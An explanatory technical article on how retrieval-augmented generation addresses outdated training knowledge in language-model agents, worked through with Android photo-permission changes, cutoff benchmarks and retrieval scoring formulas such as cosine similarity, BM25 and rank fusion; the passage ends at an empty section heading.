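# Retrieval-augmented generation and outdated knowledge in language-model agents

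## What does a language model know on its own, and what does retrieval add?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text from an external source and gives it to a language model before the model answers. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text that ends at some date. This training does not cover later changes to laws, prices and technical manuals. A RAG system keeps such changeable material in a database outside the model, where people can correct it, and looks up what it needs for each task.

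Android, Google's operating system for phones, is a good example of the difficulty. Google publishes a major revision of its specification every year and identifies each version by a number, the API level. (An API is the set of functions, fields and rules through which one program uses another.) Up to API level 32, an app had to ask the user for a permission called `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` to read other apps' photos. An app that targets level 33, released in 2022, has to ask for `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` instead. Both names are common in public code, so a model can easily have learned both, and a programmer needs the specification for the level the app targets to know which one to use.

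### Parametric knowledge and the training cutoff

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from those weights without looking anything up. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) report an example in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. When they gave BART, a model with 400 million weights, the opening words "The Sun", it continued with "The Sun Also Rises", the title of a Hemingway novel. BART had no document to draw on, so the title came from its weights.

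A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a release date of September 1, 2026 and training data up to June, so the model was at least two months out of date at release. A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. For example, Anthropic's comparison of its models lists the same June cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

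Developers can fine-tune a finished model, which means continuing to train it on new text. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (November 2026), Tang, Li and colleagues explain why this is often not an option. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which are not available for many commercial models. Its cost grows with the amount of data, and it can degrade the model's existing abilities. Leaving the model without the new knowledge is also a problem, because a model that lacks a fact tends to invent one. Even when its answer is right, it cannot point to the passage that supports it.

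### Context, agents and tools

The context is all the text that a model receives for one step of work: its instructions, the history so far and any retrieved passages. Contexts can now be very large. GPT-6 Astra's holds 1,050,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for each of its current models. Text in the context affects the current answer but doesn't change the model's weights. If a model reads the definition of a permission today, the definition won't be in its context tomorrow unless a program adds it again.

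An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the context, runs the tools and starts the next round. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the context.

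The model finds out which tools it has from tool definitions, which are also in the context. Each definition gives a tool's name, description and arguments. Many agents get these definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. Under the MCP specification, a program called a server sends its list of tools on request and can notify the agent's software when the list changes. A sample call on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses a tool called `search` with one argument, the query "otters".

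Tool definitions are a simple example of knowledge from outside a model's weights. An agent can use a tool written yesterday because the definition is in its context. A harness can include every definition when there are only ten tools, but Android's specification has many thousands of functions, fields and permissions, so some component has to choose which ones to include.

### How a basic RAG system works

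Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the source documents into entries, the individual records that the system will later find. Lewis and colleagues split the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. Blocks of fixed length are quick to make, but Tang and colleagues note that they break content off mid-thought, so the system indexes incomplete ideas. A reference manual can be split more cleanly, with one entry for each permission or function.

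An embedding model then converts every entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The system stores the embeddings in an index alongside the original text.

Suppose a programmer asks which permission an app for API level 36 needs to read a user's photos. The system computes an embedding of this query and runs a similarity search, which finds the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The search returns the top-k, the k highest-ranked entries. The designer chooses k; Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 and to 10. The system copies the text of those entries into the context next to the question, and the model generates its answer from both.

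The model receives only the text of the top-ranked entries from the database. If the definition of `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` ranks eleventh and k is ten, the model has to rely on its parametric knowledge or on whatever the ten entries it received suggest. A larger k reduces that risk, but models make poorer use of a context as it gets longer. Many systems therefore add steps, such as rewriting the question before the search or having a second model reorder the results so that fewer entries need to go into the context.

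### The original formula

The system that Lewis and colleagues built had two parts: a retriever, which embeds the question and ranks the documents, and a generator, the BART model, which writes the answer. They expressed the probability of an answer as a sum over the retrieved documents:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), where z runs over the top-k documents

Here x is the input (such as a question), y is a possible answer, and z is one document. The term p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives document z for this question, and it rises as the embeddings of the question and document match more closely. The term p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes y when its input contains the question and that document. Multiplying the two terms for each document and adding up the products gives the overall probability of y.

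Suppose the retriever finds two entries and gives the current definition a weight of 0.8 and an old one a weight of 0.2. The generator writes `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` with probability 0.9 when its input contains the current definition and 0.1 when it contains the old one. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The formula has an "approximately equal" sign because Lewis and colleagues summed over only the top-k of the 21 million blocks. In this version of the model, RAG-Sequence, each term in the sum uses one document for the entire answer. The other version, RAG-Token, computes a new sum for each token, so different documents can contribute to different parts of a sentence. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz question about Hemingway, one document dominated the sum as it produced the title "A Farewell to Arms" and another as it produced "The Sun Also Rises".

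The training used no labels showing which document was right for each question. The team adjusted the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions to make correct answers more probable under the sum. They kept the part that embeds documents fixed so that they didn't have to embed all 21 million blocks again as training went on.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system's answer exactly matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. T5-11B, a far larger model without retrieval, scored 34.5%. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right, using either clues in the documents or knowledge stored in its weights.

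Most systems no longer compute the sum. According to Tang and colleagues, the default is to concatenate the question and all the retrieved passages in a single prompt, which works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt. This is simpler, but it no longer uses the retriever's weights. When a prompt contains both an old definition and a current one, the model has to resolve the contradiction itself.

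### Swapping the index

In the 2020 paper's most relevant experiment on outdated knowledge, Lewis and colleagues tested whether they could update what the system knew by changing the documents but not the model. They compared their main index, built from a December 2018 Wikipedia snapshot, with a second index built from a December 2016 snapshot. For each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between those dates, they asked the system a question of the same form, such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with each index. They scored the answers against the office-holders of both years.

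| Correct answer taken from | With the 2016 index | With the 2018 index |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders in 2016 | 70% | 12% |
| Leaders in 2018 | 4% | 68% |

Of 82 questions, 70% is about 57 correct answers and 4% is about three. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

The weights were identical in every cell of the table, but the answers changed with the documents. A system answering mainly from parametric knowledge would have named the same people whichever index it had. The team had fine-tuned the system with the 2018 index, yet it did just as well with the 2016 one, so it had learned to take the answer from whatever passage it got. The update required only a new set of files, whereas a model without retrieval would have needed further training. Lewis and colleagues call such a memory "human-writable" because it consists of plain text that a person can edit. For Android,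 the equivalent is replacing the entry for a permission when a new API level changes it.

Given the 2016 index, the system almost never named the leader of 2018. It did not detect that its documents were two years old, and it returned former leaders as readily as current ones. RAG moves the problem of outdated knowledge from the model's weights to the database, where it is much easier to fix, but someone still has to update the database.

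The test was also easy in some ways. Each question had a short answer that a single passage could supply, and BART is tiny by current standards, so it had little knowledge of its own that could conflict with the documents. The result shows that replacing the documents can update the answers, but not how closely a much larger model will follow a retrieved definition that contradicts what it learned in training.

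### From a fixed first step to a tool

In the 2020 design, every question triggered one search, and the generator then used the results to write an answer. Tang and colleagues call this a linear workflow and still recommend it as the default for simple questions over a well-indexed collection. Its weakness is that the generator cannot trigger another search if the query was bad or the results are insufficient.

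Designers first responded by building systems that search in loops. IRCoT uses each step of the model's written reasoning as the next search query, and FLARE searches again whenever the model has low confidence in its next sentence. Tang and colleagues classify systems by who controls the process, so repeated searching alone does not make a system agentic. A pipeline follows rules its designer fixed in advance, including any loops, whereas in agentic RAG the model chooses while it works whether to search, what to search for, which source to use and when to stop.

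Models gained that control in stages. Self-RAG trained a model to produce markers that signal whether it needs a passage and whether the passage it got is any good. Search-o1 lets a model search on demand in the middle of its reasoning. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to teach it to alternate between reasoning and searching. By 2026, retrieval in systems of this kind was one of the tools an agent could call any number of times, or not at all.

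For example, an agent updating an old Android app might look up `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` and read that, from API level 33, it no longer gives access to photos. The agent can then search for the replacement permission by name, and after that for the code that requests it. The later queries depend on earlier results, so a single search at the start could not have covered them.

The extra searches take time. Tang and colleagues cite measurements from Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions by difficulty. Answering without retrieval took 0.35 seconds per question, one retrieval took 3.08 seconds, and several rounds took 27.18. The system sent 9%, 53% and 38% of questions to these three routes, respectively. Using several rounds on questions that needed only one took about nine times as long and made the answers slightly worse, lowering F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, by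 3.7 points. An agent that can search freely therefore needs to judge when a search is worth making. It can also err by answering from parametric knowledge when it should have searched.

Agents have gained much less control over the contents of the collections they search. In the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, people assemble the collection beforehand and the agent does not modify it. Search-R1 learned to search using a Wikipedia snapshot from 2018, the same year as the newer index in the 2020 experiment. The six question sets that researchers use most to evaluate such agents also rely on fixed public collections that are older than the models being tested, so part of any score may reflect what a model already remembers. None of the six tests whether a system can keep its index current.

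## Why does outdated training data lead to wrong conclusions?

When an agent answers without searching, it relies on the knowledge in its weights. If it starts from a fact that is no longer true, it can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

Suppose a programmer asks a model which permission a new Android app needs to read other apps' photos. If the model's training data ends in 2021, it doesn't include the right answer, `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES`, which was introduced in 2022. A model whose training data covers both permissions may still give the superseded one, `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE`. But a programmer maintaining an old app that targets API level 32 does need `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE`, so a model can also go wrong by answering for the wrong version. Retraining on newer text adds the missing facts, but the old ones stay in the training data, and the model still has to work out which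 version the programmer means.

### Why older text outweighs newer text

Training shows a model a passage and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Suppose 1,000 training passages contain the words "To read the user's photos, request" followed by a permission, and 900 of them name the old permission while 100 name the new one. If nothing else in the passages separates the two groups, the average training error is −(0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the old name. The error is lowest at p = 0.9, so a model that has learned this data perfectly will usually give the outdated answer.

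After a permission changes, passages about the old one can outnumber passages about the new one for years. If people wrote 100 passages a year about the old permission for ten years, and have written 100 a year about the new one since, the new one accounts for only 23% of the total after three years (300 of 1,300) and takes ten years to reach half. These numbers are invented, but any long-lived rule that changes suddenly leaves the same kind of imbalance.

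A model could keep answers for different versions apart if every passage stated its version, but many tutorials and code samples don't. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how, without clear dates in the training data, a model can mix up versions of a fact because it treats all the text as if it came from the same time.

New text also rarely corrects the old text explicitly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and, partway through training, rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer. The models soon stopped producing the old answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they confirmed both. This was an easy case because every later sentence gave the new answer, whereas old pages stay on the web. An agent built on such a model might write the new permission in its own code and still approve the old one when reviewing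 someone else's.

The same tension appears with real facts. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a post such as head of government, chief executive or head coach. They asked four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, who holds each post. The models gave the former holder a higher probability than the successor in 53% to 54% of cases.

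Some of these errors came from missing facts and others from superseded ones. To separate them, the team asked again with a date in the question ("As of 2024, who was ...") and kept the cases in which the model could then produce the newer name. In 4% to 10% of those cases, the model had learned the newer name but gave the older one when the question had no date. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. A cue can therefore bring out a fact only if the model has already learned it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give older names because the training data repeats them more often, though they tested this only indirectly.

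### Effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that best matches a model's knowledge. This can be much earlier than the cutoff the developer reports. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

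The training data of one model family, RedPajama, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the training data came from versions older than 2023. Most of this old text came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 2023 crawl contains copies of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016. Filters meant to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

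Repeating documents in the training data can also shift a model's effective cutoff. The Pile, a training dataset, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it had effective cutoffs close to March 2020. Cheng and colleagues also tested Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats. These models had an earlier effective cutoff because older copies from web crawls made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

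*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap persists in newer models. It repeated the perplexity measurement on five OLMo2 and Llama 3 models whose training data ends in December 2023, and the best-matching Wikipedia versions were 37 to 63 months older than that. The paper also estimated which year models treat as the present by giving them openings such as "In 2022 there" and checking whether a past-tense verb was more probable than a present or future one. Across 13 models, this estimate was about 10 months off the end of the training data on average. A model can therefore treat a fairly recent year as the present even though the pages it has learned best are years older.

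Telling the model the date only partly helps. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the model's instructions, the model adopted it as the current year in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tense shifted to match in only 1.7%.

Researchers can't compute perplexity for most commercial models, so they ask questions about events with known dates instead. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 was accurate, but the model's knowledge was already patchier for events after February 2023. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. For example, Grok-4 gave November 2023, although it answered questions well about events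 up to late 2024.

The best current evidence is *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of financial facts. It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and it estimates the month in which a model's accuracy reaches its low final level. For GPT-6 Astra this was June 2026, slightly after its stated cutoff of April 30. Claude Haiku 5.5 also reached its low level in June 2026, the month of its stated cutoff, but its accuracy began to fall with questions about October 2025.

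Anthropic says that the older Claude Haiku 4.5 has training data up to July 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to February 2025. Li and colleagues also estimated February, so the model learned little from the last five months of data, although repeated sampling of the questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025.

Stated cutoffs are therefore a reasonable guide to new events. Both question sets mostly ask about things that happened once, such as an interest-rate decision, so the right answer has no earlier version to confuse it with. Android's permissions are more like the Wikipedia pages, which people rewrite over the years while old copies stay online.

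### How an agent misreads a permission list

An Android app declares the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest. Android 13 (API level 33) replaced `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` with `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` for images, `READ_MEDIA_VIDEO` for videos and `READ_MEDIA_AUDIO` for audio, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes* on Google's site for programmers. Google also added a note to the old permission's definition: "Starting in API level 33, this permission has no effect." The note appears in OmniROM's *docs*, a record of source-code changes from an independent variant of Android.

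Android 14 changed the rules again with Selected Photos Access, which lets users share particular photos and videos with an app instead of all of them (Rezgui, 2023, *Choosing the right storage experience*). According to Android Developers' *Przyznawanie częściowego dostępu do zdjęć i filmów* ("Granting partial access to photos and videos"), the feature applies to apps that target API level 34 or higher. An app with its own photo gallery can declare another permission, `READ_MEDIA_VISUAL_USER_SELECTED`, to handle a partial selection itself. If it doesn't, Android runs it in a compatibility mode.

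Suppose a company asks an agent which of two apps can read its employees' photos. Both target Android API level 36. App A declares `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` and no other storage permission. App B declares `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` and `READ_MEDIA_VISUAL_USER_SELECTED`. The agent reads both manifests correctly and applies the rules it remembers.

| Rules the agent remembers | Conclusion about app A | Conclusion about app B |
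|---|---|---|
| Android 12 | Can read all photos if the user agrees | Cannot read photos |
| Android 13 | Cannot read photos | Can read all photos if the user agrees |
| Android 14 and later | Cannot read photos | Can read all photos or only selected ones, as the user decides |

With the Android 12 rules, the agent gets both apps wrong. Its reasoning is valid: an app needs `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` to read photos, A has it and B does not, so A can read photos and B can't. The first premise was true for years and is false for these apps. With the Android 13 rules, the agent is right about A but overstates B's access whenever the user has shared only a few pictures. (Either app can also receive photos that the user chooses in Android's photo picker, which needs no storage permission.)

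The agent can't find the error from the manifest alone, which lists permissions by name but doesn't define them. Android gives no warning either, because the old name is still valid. More careful reasoning from the same premises would lead to the same conclusion, so the agent would need to look up what `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` does for an app that targets level 36.

Pęzik and colleagues saw a similar failure in medicine. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds and did not mention that 15 µg/dL had been the European Union's limit since February 2024. It also included no caveat that its information might be out of date.

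### How the errors compound

The permission check depends on one remembered rule, but longer tasks depend on many. If a conclusion rests on ten remembered premises, and each independently has a 5% chance of being outdated, the chance that at least one is outdated is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. That chance rises to 64% with 20 premises and 92% with 50. If each premise has only a 1% chance of being outdated, the figure for ten premises falls to just under 10%.

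The 5% figure and the independence of the premises are both assumptions. Outdated premises tend to come in groups. For example, a single change in Android 13 affected everything a model remembered about access to photos, videos and audio. If all ten premises depended on the same rule, they would be current or outdated together, and only 5% of conclusions would be affected. Most real tasks fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence. An outdated premise also doesn't always make the conclusion false.

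An agent can carry a wrong conclusion forward, because the conclusion of one step becomes a premise of the next. If it wrongly notes that app B can't read photos, it may leave B out of the privacy review and tell the company that only A needs attention. Each later step follows correctly from the notes, so checking only the last step won't reveal the error.

### Testing models on 29 library versions

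Software libraries are good for measuring how often models get versions wrong, because each release has a fixed list of functions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) covers the widely used Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions. The benchmark divides their functions into stable ones, identical in every version, and evolving ones, which a release added, removed or changed. Evolving functions made up between 33% and 71% of the total, depending on the library.

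The benchmark has about 124,000 items in three tasks:

- **API calling:** The model fills in a missing function call in real code from a project that uses a known library version.
- **API identification:** The model receives a description of a function, with the name removed, and has to name it.
- **Signature recall:** The model receives a function's name and a library version and has to list the function's parameters.

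The models worked without tools or extended reasoning, so the scores reflect parametric knowledge. These are the average scores for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
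| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |

Even the strongest models lost 5 to 10 points on evolving functions. The gap is shrinking, and GPT-5.4's gap is less than half of GPT-5.1's. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, too late to be tested.

The gap was smallest for old library versions and grew towards the newest. Training cutoffs alone don't explain this, because the same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are all later than every version in the test. Scores on stable functions stayed flat across the same releases. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how much code using each version existed by the time of training. This fits the repetition effect in the Wikipedia data, since a recent release can be in the training data and still be outweighed by older material.

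Naming the required version in the prompt changed some of the models' answers but left their accuracy about the same, which suggests that they had no separate knowledge of each version. With extended reasoning, naming the version raised accuracy on evolving PyTorch functions by only 1.7 to 2.8 points. Reasoning raised scores overall, but the gap still widened towards recent releases.

Giving models a description of the required function, taken from the documentation with the name removed, raised their accuracy on API calling by 10 to 20 points, so they could clearly use relevant text in their context. However, part of the gain probably came from learning which function the programmer wanted, since the surrounding code often leaves this unclear. The description did not include the function's parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a complete, current definition would help.

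When the models chose the wrong function, they usually picked a real function that was wrong for the purpose or invented one, and rarely chose one from another version. They confused versions more often when recalling function signatures. For functions whose parameters had changed, roughly 4% to 14% of the parameters they listed belonged to a different version of the same function.

Cipollone and colleagues warn that these errors give the model no signal to look anything up. A model unaware of a change falls back on familiar functions, which often still run in the required version. The code then passes automatic checks, so nothing prompts a search. In one run, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, each of which stated the required version, but the model never used the tool.

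The benchmark covers only Python, and its main libraries are scientific. The team found the same pattern in three other libraries, Django, Transformers and aiohttp, but did not test Android.

### The versions that models choose

Earlier models had similar problems. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested code completion and found that every model had trouble with deprecated functions, which remain in a library although its maintainers advise against using them. The results varied with the surrounding code and how the function was deprecated.

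Models also choose library versions themselves when they write a program and list the libraries it needs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and asked for code with library versions. The versions clustered around a few popular releases from 9 to 31 months before each model's cutoff.

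Old library versions can be unsafe. When a model specified versions for a task, 37% to 56% of the time at least one had a publicly listed security vulnerability. In one example, a model wrote working code that used version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, which installs normally but has seven known vulnerabilities. In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerabilities had become public before the model's training cutoff. The warnings may have been in the training data, but the models still chose the versions that older code used most.

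The library versions the models chose often didn't work with the code either. When the models wrote versions next to each import, the code passed its tests only 6% to 49% of the time, and a separate experiment traced the installation failures to the versions rather than the code. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Giving them version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced the vulnerabilities and compatibility failures. Adding retrieved information improved compatibility a little further, but many programs still failed.

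## How does similarity search choose which definition the model reads?

The model reads only the top-k entries, so the ranking determines whether it gets the current definition, an old one or neither. Most systems rank entries by comparing embeddings. Many add a keyword search, and some use a second model to reorder the results.

### Cosine similarity

One can picture an embedding as an arrow pointing in some direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

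cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b is the number you get when you multiply the two lists of numbers position by position and add up the results. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. A cosine similarity of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a programmer asks, "Which permission lets an app read files from external storage?" Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these invented ones have three:

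| Text | Embedding | Length | Dot product with query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | | |
| Old definition, `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Current definition, `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 11 | 11 / 15 = 0.73 |
| Camera permission | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The old definition ranks first because it is about external storage, as is the query, while the current one is about images. The formula does not include whether a definition still applies. If k is 1, the model reads only the old definition, and if k is 2, it reads both and has to choose between them.

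### How an embedding model learns what is similar

Developers train embedding models on pairs of matching texts, usually a question and a passage that answers it. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) lists SBERT, DPR, E5 and EmbeddingGemma among the popular ones. During training, the model embeds a batch of pairs and compares each question with every passage in the batch, treating the passages that belong to other questions as wrong answers. Training adjusts the weights so that each question's embedding moves closer to the embedding of its own passage and further from the others.

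A common measure of the error is called InfoNCE:

loss = −ln( exp(s₊ / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ) )

s₊ is the cosine similarity between the question and its matching passage, and the sum runs over all passages in the batch, including the matching one. The temperature τ is a small constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability of picking the matching passage.

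With the similarities from the table and τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.91 for the old definition and 0.09 for the current one. If the training data pairs this question with the old definition, the loss is only 0.10 and the weights hardly change. If it pairs the question with the current definition, the loss is 2.4, and training moves the question's embedding towards the current definition. The training pairs therefore determine what the model treats as similar. If most of the pairs about Android storage were written before 2022, training strengthens the link between storage questions and the old permission.

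An embedding model also works best on text like its training data. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), embedding models clearly beat keyword search on familiar subjects but consistently fall behind it on unfamiliar ones, such as the biomedical questions in the BioASQ test. The specialised vocabulary is part of the reason. Embedding models could have the same problem with a platform manual full of newly coined names.

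### Searching a large database quickly

The simplest search compares the query with every entry. The 2020 RAG experiments used 21 million Wikipedia entries, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Comparing a query with all of them takes about 16 billion multiplications, and the embeddings fill about 65 gigabytes. Large systems therefore use approximate search, which is much faster but sometimes misses an entry that belongs in the results.

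One popular method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each entry to some of its nearest neighbours in a graph with several layers. The top layer holds a few entries with long-distance links, and the bottom layer holds every entry. A search starts at the top and moves to whichever linked entry is closest to the query. When no linked entry is closer than the current one, it drops down a layer and continues from there. On the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates found so far and returns the k closest.

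This way, the search compares the query with a small fraction of the database. It misses an entry if no chain of links leads to it from the entries already visited. A longer candidate list makes misses less likely but slows the search.

Another method compresses the embeddings. Product quantization, for example, might split each list of 768 numbers into 96 groups of eight. It replaces each group with the number of the most similar of 256 standard patterns, which takes one byte. An embedding then takes 96 bytes instead of 3,072, and the whole Wikipedia index takes about 2 gigabytes. This loses some precision, since two entries with nearly the same embedding can be compressed to the same 96 bytes. Bangachev and colleagues prove that embeddings can be compressed more coarsely when the gap between the scores of right and wrong entries is wider. Many systems fetch extra candidates with the compressed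 embeddings and then recompute their similarities with the full ones.

A database of one platform's definitions may not need approximate search. If it has 50,000 entries with 1,000 numbers each, comparing the query with every entry takes 50 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor finishes in a small fraction of a second. This exact search removes one possible reason for missing the right definition.

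### Keyword scoring

Keyword search ranks entries by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. The number of times t appears in entry d is f, the entry's length in words is |d|, and L is the average length of an entry. The constants k₁ (unrelated to the k in top-k) and b are usually around 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

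IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of entries and n is the number that contain t. Suppose a database has 10,000 entries, of which three contain `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` and 2,000 contain the word "permission". The IDF is 7.96 for the identifier and 1.61 for "permission". In an entry of average length that contains each of them once, the rest of the formula equals 1, so the identifier adds about five times as much to the score as "permission" does.

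Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k₁ = 1.2, three mentions add 1.57 times as much as one, and no number of mentions adds more than 2.2 times as much. The constant b lowers the scores of long entries, which are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

### Merging and reranking

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a cosine similarity is never above 1 and a BM25 score can be 20 or more. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions:

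score(d) = Σ 1 / (c + rank of d in each list)

The constant c is usually 60. Suppose the query is "What does `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` allow?" and the two searches give these invented rankings:

| Entry | Rank by embedding | Rank by BM25 | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 |
| `READ_MEDIA_VIDEO` | 2 | 4 | 1/62 + 1/64 = 0.0318 |
| `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` | 1 | 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 |

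Fusion ranks the right entry first, but only by a small margin. BM25 may have scored that entry far above every other one, but fusion uses only its first-place rank and discards the size of the lead.

A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with one candidate entry and scores how well they match. It can check the entry against the question itself, whereas an embedding model has to summarise the entry before the question is asked. Reranking is much slower, since the reranker runs once for every candidate. A typical design fetches 50 candidates with the fast searches, reranks them and passes the best five to the language model. A reranker can't recover an entry that the fast searches missed.

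BM25 helps most when the query contains an exact identifier such as `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES`, because the name is rare and matches letter for letter. This advantage depends on the software not splitting the name at the underscores into three common words. An embedding model breaks the name into pieces, so it can give `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` and `READ_MEDIA_VIDEO` similar embeddings. Fusion preserves part of BM25's advantage, and a reranker helps if the right entry is among its candidates. Before any search, a system can try looking up the name directly, which is simpler.

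BM25 does badly when the query and the entry use different words. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* with questions about which people like which things. When they replaced words in the entries with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of the embedding model Qwen3 Embedding fell by 39%. A programmer who asks how a gallery app can show the user's pictures needs a search by meaning, because the question doesn't include the name of a permission.

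### Designing the entries

Each definition in a manual should have its own entry. If one entry covers ten permissions, its embedding blends all ten and matches a question about any one of them less closely. Separate entries also mean that correcting a definition changes only one record.

When a program splits a long definition into separate entries, each entry should start with the name of what it defines. For example, Google's warning that the old storage permission no longer has any effect uses only the phrase "this permission". If the warning ends up in its own entry, that entry doesn't contain the words `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE`, and neither search can match it to that permission.

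The version belongs in a field of its own. An embedding of "requires API level 33" is very close to one of "requires API level 34", while a database can compare the numbers 33 and 34 exactly. An entry for `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` could have these fields:

- **Name:** `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES`
- **Kind:** permission
- **First API level:** 33
- **Text:** the name followed by the official definition
- **Source:** the page the definition came from

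The program would embed only the text and use the other fields for exact lookups and filtering.

The best k depends on how many entries a question needs. A question about one named permission needs one, but an agent replacing `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` needs five: the old definition, the three media permissions and the one for partial access. A k of 5 would then leave no room for a single irrelevant entry. At 200 tokens per definition, ten entries take up 2,000 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context. The main drawback of a larger k is that it also brings in similar but wrong definitions. A reasonable starting point is to fetch many candidates, rerank them and pass on five to ten. The designer can then test on real questions how often these include the right entry.

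### Describing Android apps with retrieved definitions

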